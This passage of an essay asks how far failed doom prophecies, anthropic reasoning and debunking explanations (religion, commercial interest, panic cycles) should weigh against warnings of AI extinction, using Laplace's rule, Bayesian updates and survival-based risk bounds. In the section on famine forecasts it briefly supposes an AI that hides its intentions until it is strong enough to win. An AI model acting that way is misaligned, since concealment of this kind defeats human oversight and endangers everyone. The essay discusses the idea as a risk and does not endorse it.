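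A fair count of past warnings would need a rule, fixed in advance, for which ones to include, such as every warning of mass death that one newspaper printed over a century. It would also need a rule for what counts as coming true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, as the workers had feared, but few people today would call the result a catastrophe. Until somebody makes such a count, the claim that nearly all past warnings failed is only an impression. It seems right for predictions of the end of the world but wrong for warnings about particular products, such as cigarettes.

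Warnings about AI also have more expert support than warnings about coffee ever had. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. But some false alarms had expert support as well. *Will AI Destroy the World?* points out that a committee of atomic scientists led by Einstein warned in 1946 that the bomb was certain to end civilisation.

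### What twenty failures can prove

Suppose the sceptics are right about the reference class, and that all of 20 earlier alarms failed. Laplace, who saw how the small risk of a comet strike adds up over time, also devised a rule for this kind of problem. If *s* out of *n* past cases came true, the chance that the next one will is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

The rule follows from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every rate of success between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For 20 alarms and no successes, it gives 1/22, or about 4.5%.

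| Past alarms | How many came true | Chance that the next one will |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | 0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The result doubles if one of the 20 warnings was sound, as the one about the ozone layer was. Even without that change, a 4.5% chance of killing eight billion people means 360 million expected deaths. A sceptic who relied on this calculation alone would still have to support a large effort to prevent the disaster.

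The 4.5% figure is a poor estimate of the danger from AI, though, because Laplace's rule gives a chance of one half when there are no past cases, which is an absurd place to start for the end of the world. Suppose someone starts at 1% instead and holds that view as firmly as if it came from 100 earlier cases. After 20 false alarms, their estimate falls only to 1/120, or about 0.8%, because they already expected the alarms to be false. The result depends mainly on what people believed before they looked at the record.

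The rule also treats all cases as alike. A doctor who knows that one in 22 patients with a certain symptom has a serious disease will still run tests, and will trust a reliable test over the average. Similarly, past alarms can provide a first guess about AI, but evidence about what AI systems can do and how they behave should count for more as it accumulates.

### Forecasts that nobody can catch out

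Mueller also complains that today's alarmists are more "cagey" than Morgenthau, who flatly predicted nuclear war and lost credibility as the years passed. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade, and humanity survives, Mueller expects the forecaster to claim to have been "90 percent right".

We can work out how much a safe decade should count against such a forecast. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true risk for the decade is 10% and that it is 0.1%. A safe decade had a 90% chance of happening on the first view and a 99.9% chance on the second. Afterwards, the probability that the 10% view was right is

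0.9/(0.9 + 0.999) = 47%

The table repeats this for bolder forecasts, each starting at even odds against the 0.1% view.

| Forecast chance of extinction in the decade | Probability that the forecast was right, after a safe decade |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 95% | 5% |

Mueller is right that a safe decade barely weakens a 10% forecast. Reducing confidence in that forecast to 5% would take almost three centuries of safe decades. Forecasts that give catastrophe a higher probability lose more credibility when it doesn't happen. Bailey's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* quotes Bertrand Russell telling *Playboy* in 1963 that the odds were "about three to one against survival" to the end of the century. That is a 75% chance of extinction, so by the same arithmetic our survival reduced Russell's credibility considerably but didn't eliminate it.

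Anyone who gives catastrophe a small probability is hard to prove wrong, including the sceptic who says 0.1%. A safe decade doesn't vindicate the person who said 10%, because the person who said 0.1% gave a slightly better forecast.

Forecasts without dates are even harder to test. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three but has given no dates. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker, a psychologist long sceptical of such scenarios, calls these figures "moods with decimal points".

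Forecasts with short deadlines are easier to test. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 saw perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year. He counted death, enslavement and the side effects of a disaster, such as major wars. One quiet year would lower confidence in such a forecast only from 50% to 44%, again with 0.1% as the rival estimate. If someone repeated the forecast every year for ten years and nothing happened, confidence in it would fall to about 10%.

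Pessimists Archive says Yudkowsky should name a date by which he would admit that he was wrong. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people conclude that the reason for expecting the end was mistaken. That is a fair question for Ehrlich, who had named a decade and at 90 still believed that he had only got the dates wrong. It fits Yudkowsky less well, because his central claim is that everyone will probably die if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI. The passing of years can't refute this claim until such an AI exists.

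Critics are exasperated that Yudkowsky and Soares's predictions are hard to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of an AI company, make this objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Yudkowsky has occasionally been more specific. He once said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which they will reach in about 2028, but "a fair chance" is vague enough to fit either outcome.

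Reassurances should also be judged by when they were made. In 2023 Pessimists Archive doubted that anyone was close to building the kind of machine Yudkowsky feared. That doubt is much less comforting now that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Would anyone be left to record a success?

If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Because of this observer selection effect, any list of past extinction predictions contains only failed ones, however dangerous the world has been.

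*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that natural disasters that could wipe out humanity look rarer than they are, because only survivors can look back at the record. In its example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 planets with these odds, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. If the survivors took 9% as the risk of an eruption, their estimate would be 5.5 times too low.

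Estimates based on history understate the risk more for deadlier disasters. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we should have no confidence in such estimates. By this reasoning, humanity's survival so far would not be evidence that we are safe from any danger that was certain to kill everyone.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas accepts the arithmetic about the planets but points out that it starts from a known risk and works out what survivors would see. Real people must infer an unknown risk from what they see, including the fact that they have survived for a long time. Long survival is unlikely if deadly disasters are common, so counting it as evidence removes the bias.

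A small example shows how. Suppose people look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived, and ten quiet periods. They want to compare a risk of one in two per period with a risk of one in 11. The chances of this history are:

- at one in two: 11 × 1/2 × 0.1 × (1/2)¹⁰
- at one in 11: 11 × 1/11 × 0.1 × (10/11)¹⁰

The 0.1 chance of surviving the eruption appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining factors favour the lower risk, which is the rate people observed, by about 72 to 1.

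Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, who watches the Earth from a planet with no dangerous volcanoes. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so her evidence has no survivors' bias. If she saw the Earth go a very long time without a fatal eruption, she would rightly conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on the Earth, knows the same facts. The only relevant thing he knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should be evidence about volcanoes.

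Survivors' bias is a problem in other settings. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found some centenarians anyway. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be excellent evidence for it. Thomas's opponents assume our position is like the first case, but nobody searched for a surviving planet and put us on it.

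*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point by imagining a planet where a catastrophe never kills everyone but may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. The inhabitants can then consider what a blue sky implies about past catastrophes without having to account for their own existence.

Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, although he acknowledges that it rests on a controversial assumption, that people should match their beliefs to the known chances even when a chance event affects how many people will exist. If he is right, the scientists who were reassured around 1900 by life's long survival were reasoning better than their later critics allowed. Sceptics about AI may also count humanity's survival as evidence, but how strong that evidence is remains to be seen.

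### How much survival can rule out

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has discovered. If the risk of extinction has been constant at a rate of μ per year, the chance of lasting *t* years is

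e^(−μ*t*)

If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

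Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors worried about survivorship bias, because a species may need a long time to develop science, and would then always find a long past behind it. They concluded that the bias would be serious only if science almost never arose early. Otherwise, in a very dangerous world, most of the few species that survived long enough to develop science would have done so quickly and would look back on a short history. On Thomas's view, no correction is needed. Other evidence also fits the limits. *Homo erectus*, for example, lasted more than 1.7 million years.

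These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. For newer dangers, the same method gives much weaker limits. The last column below shows the annual risk that would have left humanity a 10% chance of surviving to the end of 2026.

| Danger | Years survived | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 2.8% |
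| AI since the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 44% |

Four years without an AI catastrophe are very weak evidence that the risk is low. Even the 44% figure assumes that the risk has been constant since 2022, and AI can do much more now than it could then.

A 10% risk from AI over a decade is about 1% a year, some 900 times the upper limit on natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year. Anyone who believes in a risk that high needs a good reason, but our species' long survival doesn't count against it, because our ancestors never faced AI. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors make the same point about nuclear weapons. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk.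 They think technology probably threatens us more than nature does, though they admit that this is much more speculative.

### The doomsday argument

Another argument about our place in history leads to the alarming conclusion that humanity will probably end sooner than we think. The physicist Brandon Carter devised this "doomsday argument" and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. Carter never published on doomsday as such, according to *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*

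Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total will be 200 billion if humanity ends soon and 200 trillion if it lasts, and that you give the early end a 1% chance. Suppose also that you are a random pick from everyone who will ever live. Your chance of being the 100-billionth person is then one in 200 billion if the end comes early and one in 200 trillion if it comes late. Because that position is a thousand times more likely with an early end, the odds of an early end rise from 1 to 99 to 1,000 to 99, or a 91% probability.

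A person in the Stone Age who argued in the same way would have been badly wrong, but most people are not among the very first humans, so most people who used the argument would not be so badly wrong.

The main objection is that the argument includes your place in the order but leaves out the fact that you exist at all. If a thousand times as many people will live, there are a thousand times as many chances for you to be one of them. Giving the larger population a thousand times more weight exactly cancels the effect, and the probability of an early end goes back to 1%.

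This reply has its own odd consequence, which Bostrom illustrated with a "presumptuous philosopher". In his example, physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies that the universe contains a trillion times more people than the other does. The philosopher tells them they don't need an experiment, because the theory with more people is almost certainly true. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) also denies that the extra weight defeats the doomsday argument, and concludes that the risk of a global catastrophe is above 0.2% a year, which comes to about 18% over a century.

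Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, offers a way to reject the doomsday argument, based on the principle he later used against the anthropic shadow. If you know there is a 1% chance that humanity will end early, you should be 1% confident that it will, and learning which human you are should not change that.

Nobody has settled this dispute, so resting a case about AI on either side would be unwise. The doomsday argument also treats you as a random member of some group, and its result changes if that group includes Neanderthals or conscious machines that don't yet exist. Even a sound version would make every kind of early extinction more likely in the same proportion, so it would give no reason to worry about AI more than about disease.

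### Why failed forecasts of famine and war are better evidence

A famine or a war leaves survivors who can record that somebody predicted it. A list of such predictions could therefore include successes, and if it includes few, we learn something about how reliable the forecasters are. This is true whether or not Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow.

Some of these predictions came true. People in the 1930s who expected another European war, including Baldwin, were right, though Baldwin greatly overestimated what bombers would do. We can compare the successful predictions with the failed ones to see which kinds of forecaster and argument did well, but we can't do this for predictions of extinction.

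We can also find out why a forecast of famine failed. Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of deaths, and we know how plant breeders and farmers prevented them. Russell's three-to-one odds are much harder to judge, because the world would look much the same today whether he exaggerated the danger or was right and we were lucky.

These forecasts are better evidence, but they concern a danger less similar to AI catastrophe. Famines build up over months or years. Prices rise, farmers plant more, governments send food, and other countries can see the danger coming. Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to expect people to adapt to the slower harms of AI, such as fraud or lost jobs, but a weaker reason to expect them to cope with a machine that hid its intentions until it was strong enough to win, since they might get no warning and no second chance.

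A failed prediction also doesn't prove that people were right to ignore it. Mueller himself quotes a *New York Times* editorial from September 2026 arguing that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If some predicted disasters never happened because people decided to prevent them, those cases are a reason to act on warnings. If governments in 1987 had dismissed the threat to the ozone layer because Ehrlich's famines had not arrived, the world would have lost much of that layer.

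## Explaining fear of extinction by religion, interest or social mood

Some critics set aside the record of past predictions and attribute the fear of extinction by AI to religion, commercial interest or the mood of the times. Each explanation can serve as a debunking argument, which discredits a belief by explaining why people hold it, without testing whether it is true.

Korman (2019) gives an example in *Debunking arguments*. A reader believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that its author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any distant planet. The reader should stop believing the book, although the events might have happened by luck. The argument has two steps: the facts do not explain the belief, and anyone who realises this loses their grounds for holding it. Neither step shows that the belief is false.

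Such an argument has force when people would hold the belief whether or not it were true. *Debunking Arguments against Theistic Belief* contrasts someone who can see that an office door is open with parents who think their child is the smartest in the class. If the door were shut, the first person would believe that it was shut. Most of the parents would go on believing what they do regardless. (One of them may still be right.)

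Many beliefs fall somewhere in between. Suppose you put the chance of some danger at 10%, and an expert then warns you about it. If the expert had a chance *a* of giving the warning were the danger real, and a chance *b* were it not, your new estimate should be

0.1*a*/(0.1*a* + 0.9*b*)

| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Your estimate after the warning |
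|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |

In the first row, the debunkers are completely right that the expert would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real. But that only returns the estimate to 10%. Lowering it further would require evidence about the danger itself.

### Religious inheritance

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compares popular books about robots with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He focuses on the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both expect machines to become far more intelligent than people, and they expect people to live forever by copying their minds into machines. They also expect powerful computers to resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail.

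In an earlier article, also called *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he identifies three marks of early apocalyptic thought. Believers feel alienated in this world, long for a new, heavenly one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that human bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and they look forward to a better existence in cyberspace. They also think technological progress makes the change inevitable, as the ancient writers thought God's plan did.

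*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* supports the religious explanation with a comparison to Japan (Geraci, 2010). In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rocks. When Japanese factories first introduced robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. Geraci thinks this background helps people welcome robots into ordinary life.

Moravec's and Kurzweil's ideas closely parallel religious ideas of apocalypse, but both writers are hopeful. The comparison works much less well for people who expect AI to kill everyone, because a religious apocalypse has a purpose and leads to something better, at least for the saved.

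| | Ancient apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies are slow and mortal | Companies are building machines they can't control |
| What happens to people | They receive glorified bodies | They become software | They die |
| What follows | God's kingdom | A paradise in cyberspace | A world without humans |
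| Whether people can prevent it | No | No | Yes, by not building the machine |

The older pattern does partly survive in the alternative to extinction. Landau-Taylor observes in Palladium that Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence whose goals matched ours exactly would create a permanent utopia. Predicting either paradise or destruction, with little in between, resembles religious preaching. But anyone who expects a machine to be vastly more powerful than people has reason to expect extreme results, whatever religion they grew up with.

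Religious inheritance also explains the timing poorly. Christianity has shaped Western thought for well over a thousand years, but fear of AI became widespread only after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The fear has spread beyond the Jewish and Christian traditions. Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, describes how *R.U.R.*, a 1920 Czech play in which robots wipe out humanity, reached Tokyo. It alarmed a Japanese biology professor, Makoto Nishimura, so much that he set out to build benevolent robots. According to Geraci, his golden robot of 1928 looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it.

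Geraci says these beliefs matter because they influence public debate and research funding, "whether or not they are plausible", and adds that many experts consider them plausible. He does not offer his comparison as a refutation.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the historian Émile Torres instead trace the ideas to eugenics. In their 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute presents on its page DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that eugenics is the source of the ideals behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They explain why companies want to build it by pointing to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their history: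 a first wave of eugenicists tried to control who had children, and a second hoped to improve people through new technology. In a series for Truthdig, Torres traces the people racing to build AI and the people warning about it to common origins.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. It may help explain why so many people in the field take superintelligence seriously, but it can't explain why some of them want to build it quickly and others want to ban it, since the label covers both groups.

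Both groups believe that such a machine is possible and would be enormously powerful. If they inherited this belief from a utopian movement, its being right would be quite a coincidence. But Korman points out that people can have good evidence for a coincidence. A teacher who reads on the class roster that all 30 students are called Sam should be astonished, but the roster is still a good reason to believe it. Similarly, anyone who distrusts the origins of the belief in powerful AI can check what AI systems now do in mathematics and computer security.

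### The sales pitch

Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. In his view, technology companies have long cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding. Seeing AI as the product of special genius can also make it seem especially dangerous. Politicians and journalists have little practice at questioning claims about technology, so they assume the people who build AI know best what it will do. Ball thinks the myth has been so successful that the industry's leaders now seem to believe it.

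In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to. AI is extremely expensive to develop, and its makers need investors to believe in the eventual profits. A technology powerful enough to wipe out civilisation, he reasons, can "surely handle some work emails". He accepts that the risks may be real.

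This account describes how the warnings benefit the companies, but a true warning could benefit them as much as a false one. A debunker must also show that people would give the warnings even if there were no danger. Ball comes closer to this, because leaders who had come to believe their own myth would sincerely say the same thing whether or not the danger was real.

Several people have given something up to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Jacob Coxon gave up his shares when he left Anthropic. The 2024 survey that found widespread worry among AI researchers drew mostly on academics, who had no company to promote.

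These people may have other interests, since a resignation can bring fame and academics need grants. In a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Harper describes how technology billionaires have paid for research on existential risk. Elon Musk, who also builds AI, gave millions to two institutes, and a foundation run by a co-founder of Facebook pledged more than $15 million to another. This funding is a reason to look carefully at research from those institutes, but it doesn't explain the answers of academics elsewhere.

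The timing is evidence against the idea that the fear began as a sales pitch. Turing and Good warned about thinking machines decades before anyone had one to sell. Landau-Taylor reports that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, among others, to create the leading AI companies. If this is right, the founders adopted a warning that already existed. But Yudkowsky's warning seems to have promoted the technology to the people he would have wanted to stop.

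Financial interest is therefore a good reason to discount what a chief executive says shortly before selling shares. It is a weak explanation of Yudkowsky and Soares's position, since a company gains little when someone demands that governments ban its product. It also gives little reason to discount tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

### Panics and their aftermath

Harper describes an "extinction panic" as a short, intense period of pessimism about humanity's future. He thinks rapid changes in science, technology and politics set off these panics, and that they subside once people have absorbed the changes. After a world war and a pandemic, the pessimism of the 1920s extended well beyond Churchill's essay on mass suicide. H. G. Wells wrote that humanity was heading for extinction or for a degradation beyond understanding. The novelist R. Austin Freeman argued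 in 1921 that dependence on machines was degrading the species and might destroy it.

Harper calls these elite panics, because prominent people spread them, partly out of anxiety about losing their own position. Eugenics is his clearest example. In *Daedalus* (1923), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which growing embryos outside the womb had saved civilisation. It would otherwise have collapsed because what he called the "less desirable" members of the population were having more children. In 1936 another biologist, Julian Huxley, announced that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it adopted eugenics. That danger was imaginary, yet Huxley was relaxed about the real danger of atomic bombs. Soon after Hiroshima, he cheerfully told a crowd in New York that a few hundred of them might usefully melt the polar ice.

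Haldane's record is more mixed. In 1925 he also wrote that if people learned to release the energy inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that could save them from annihilation. People later learned to release it, and the danger was real, though annihilation has not followed. Haldane held both a baseless fear and a well-founded one in the same decade, so we can't use the mood of the 1920s to determine which fear was justified.

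A mood may also have the same cause as a danger. Korman discusses cases in which a third factor explains both a belief and the fact it concerns. In the 1950s, hydrogen bombs both put people at risk of extinction and made them afraid of it. If rapid progress in AI both makes AI more dangerous and makes people anxious, their anxiety is not independent of the facts, even if a pandemic and several wars have added to the anxiety.

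Harper does not use his history to dismiss the danger from AI. He argues mainly against fatalism, which he thinks can bring about the disaster it predicts, since people who consider humanity doomed have no reason to act. He also rejects complacency, which would have the same result. He wants governments to treat AI as an urgent public priority, and he points out that in 1925, less than a year after Churchill's essay, countries signed a protocol against using chemical weapons in war.

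Landau-Taylor describes a slower cycle. First, intellectuals show that some process would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right. Some of them then describe vividly how this could happen within a decade or two. These scenarios rest on weaker assumptions, which the careful writers state openly. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenarios without the assumptions. The public waits twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, often though no one has refuted the original argument. If we count from 2022, people would lose interest in the AI apocalypse between 2042 and 2052.

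Landau-Taylor also mentions predictions that never caught on. In the 1860s intellectuals worried that industrial civilisation would run out of coal, but the public took almost no notice. Engineered pandemics have never frightened the public much either. He thinks this is partly because they don't fit the story of industry destroyed by its own pride, and partly because the most capable activists chose other causes.

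This is fairly good evidence that popular fear does not follow danger closely, so popular calm is no proof of safety either. The fear of nuclear war faded after the Cold War, but the United States and Russia still have thousands of nuclear weapons. Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction must be judged on its technical merits. His strongest criticism of the AI warnings is that their reasoning jumps from "possible in principle" to "soon".

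### Do failed prophets believe harder?

In Landau-Taylor's account, the public gradually loses interest when the disaster doesn't come. Many people assume that committed believers instead become more fervent. This idea owes much to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages. They told her that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. No saucers came, and early on 21 December Martin reported a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, the believers had previously avoided publicity but now went looking for converts.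 Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the evidence. He thought people could reduce this discomfort by persuading others to share the belief.

Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan became available in early 2025, according to Bunk. Kelly used them in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025) to argue that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it. The group had recruited energetically before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none printed it, but Kelly found it in a magazine from September 1954.

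The psychologists also counted similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, yet the book describes this period as one of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier expected time, she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, which the book presents as zeal.

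Riecken took an active part in the group, which revered him as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He then came back and announced that all his doubts had gone. Festinger's notes describe how Martin brightened and started writing, and she then produced the message about the light. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group.

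The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later gathered new followers under another name, but she never defends the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her teachings. Kelly calls this recanting, which may be too strong, since her remark to the magazine sounds more like an excuse than an admission of error. He found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that the Laugheads and Martin came to believe in UFOs more deeply, and that flaws in this study do not undermine cognitive dissonance as a concept.

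Even so, other evidence counts against a general rule that groups recruit harder after a prophecy fails. Kelly cites a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group whose failed prophecy produced neither lasting conviction nor more recruiting, and a 1983 study of a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm. Jehovah's Witnesses survived several failed dates but recruited less afterwards. Scholars have probably overestimated how often such groups survive, because groups that have disappeared are harder to study.

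Critics of AI warnings therefore can't assume that a missed prediction will only make the forecasters more certain. Paul Ehrlich held on to his belief for half a century, but Ajeya Cotra and the forecasters behind *AI 2027* compared their predictions with events and published their errors.

### Explaining disbelief

James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington research institute, dismisses the question of whether people who call AI an existential threat are right, "since they are not", and asks why they say it. He blames the memory of nuclear weapons, lost faith in democratic government, and competition for attention. In 1941 the novelist C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight on to explain the mistake. James Lewis does list past panics that came to nothing, but he offers no evidence about AI systems themselves.

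His own disbelief is just as easy to explain. He fears that new rules would "stifle economies", which gives him a reason to hope the warnings are false. AI companies that want to avoid regulation have a stronger reason. President Trump called the danger a hoax while insisting that America stay ahead of China. Mood can also produce disbelief, since people tired of false alarms may ignore a true one. Geraci's religious explanation fits the optimists best. Moravec dismissed the danger of hostile machines by predicting that "antisocial software would sell poorly", and he expected machines to lead humanity to a kind of paradise.

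Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, found a similar difficulty in ethics. Philosophers who use evolution to discredit particular moral beliefs have trouble keeping the argument from discrediting all of them. Everyone's opinion about AI has causes, so a critic who debunks only one side has to explain why the other side's causes are better. If a company would call its AI safe whether or not it was, someone who puts the risk at 10% should still put it at 10% after hearing the company's claim.
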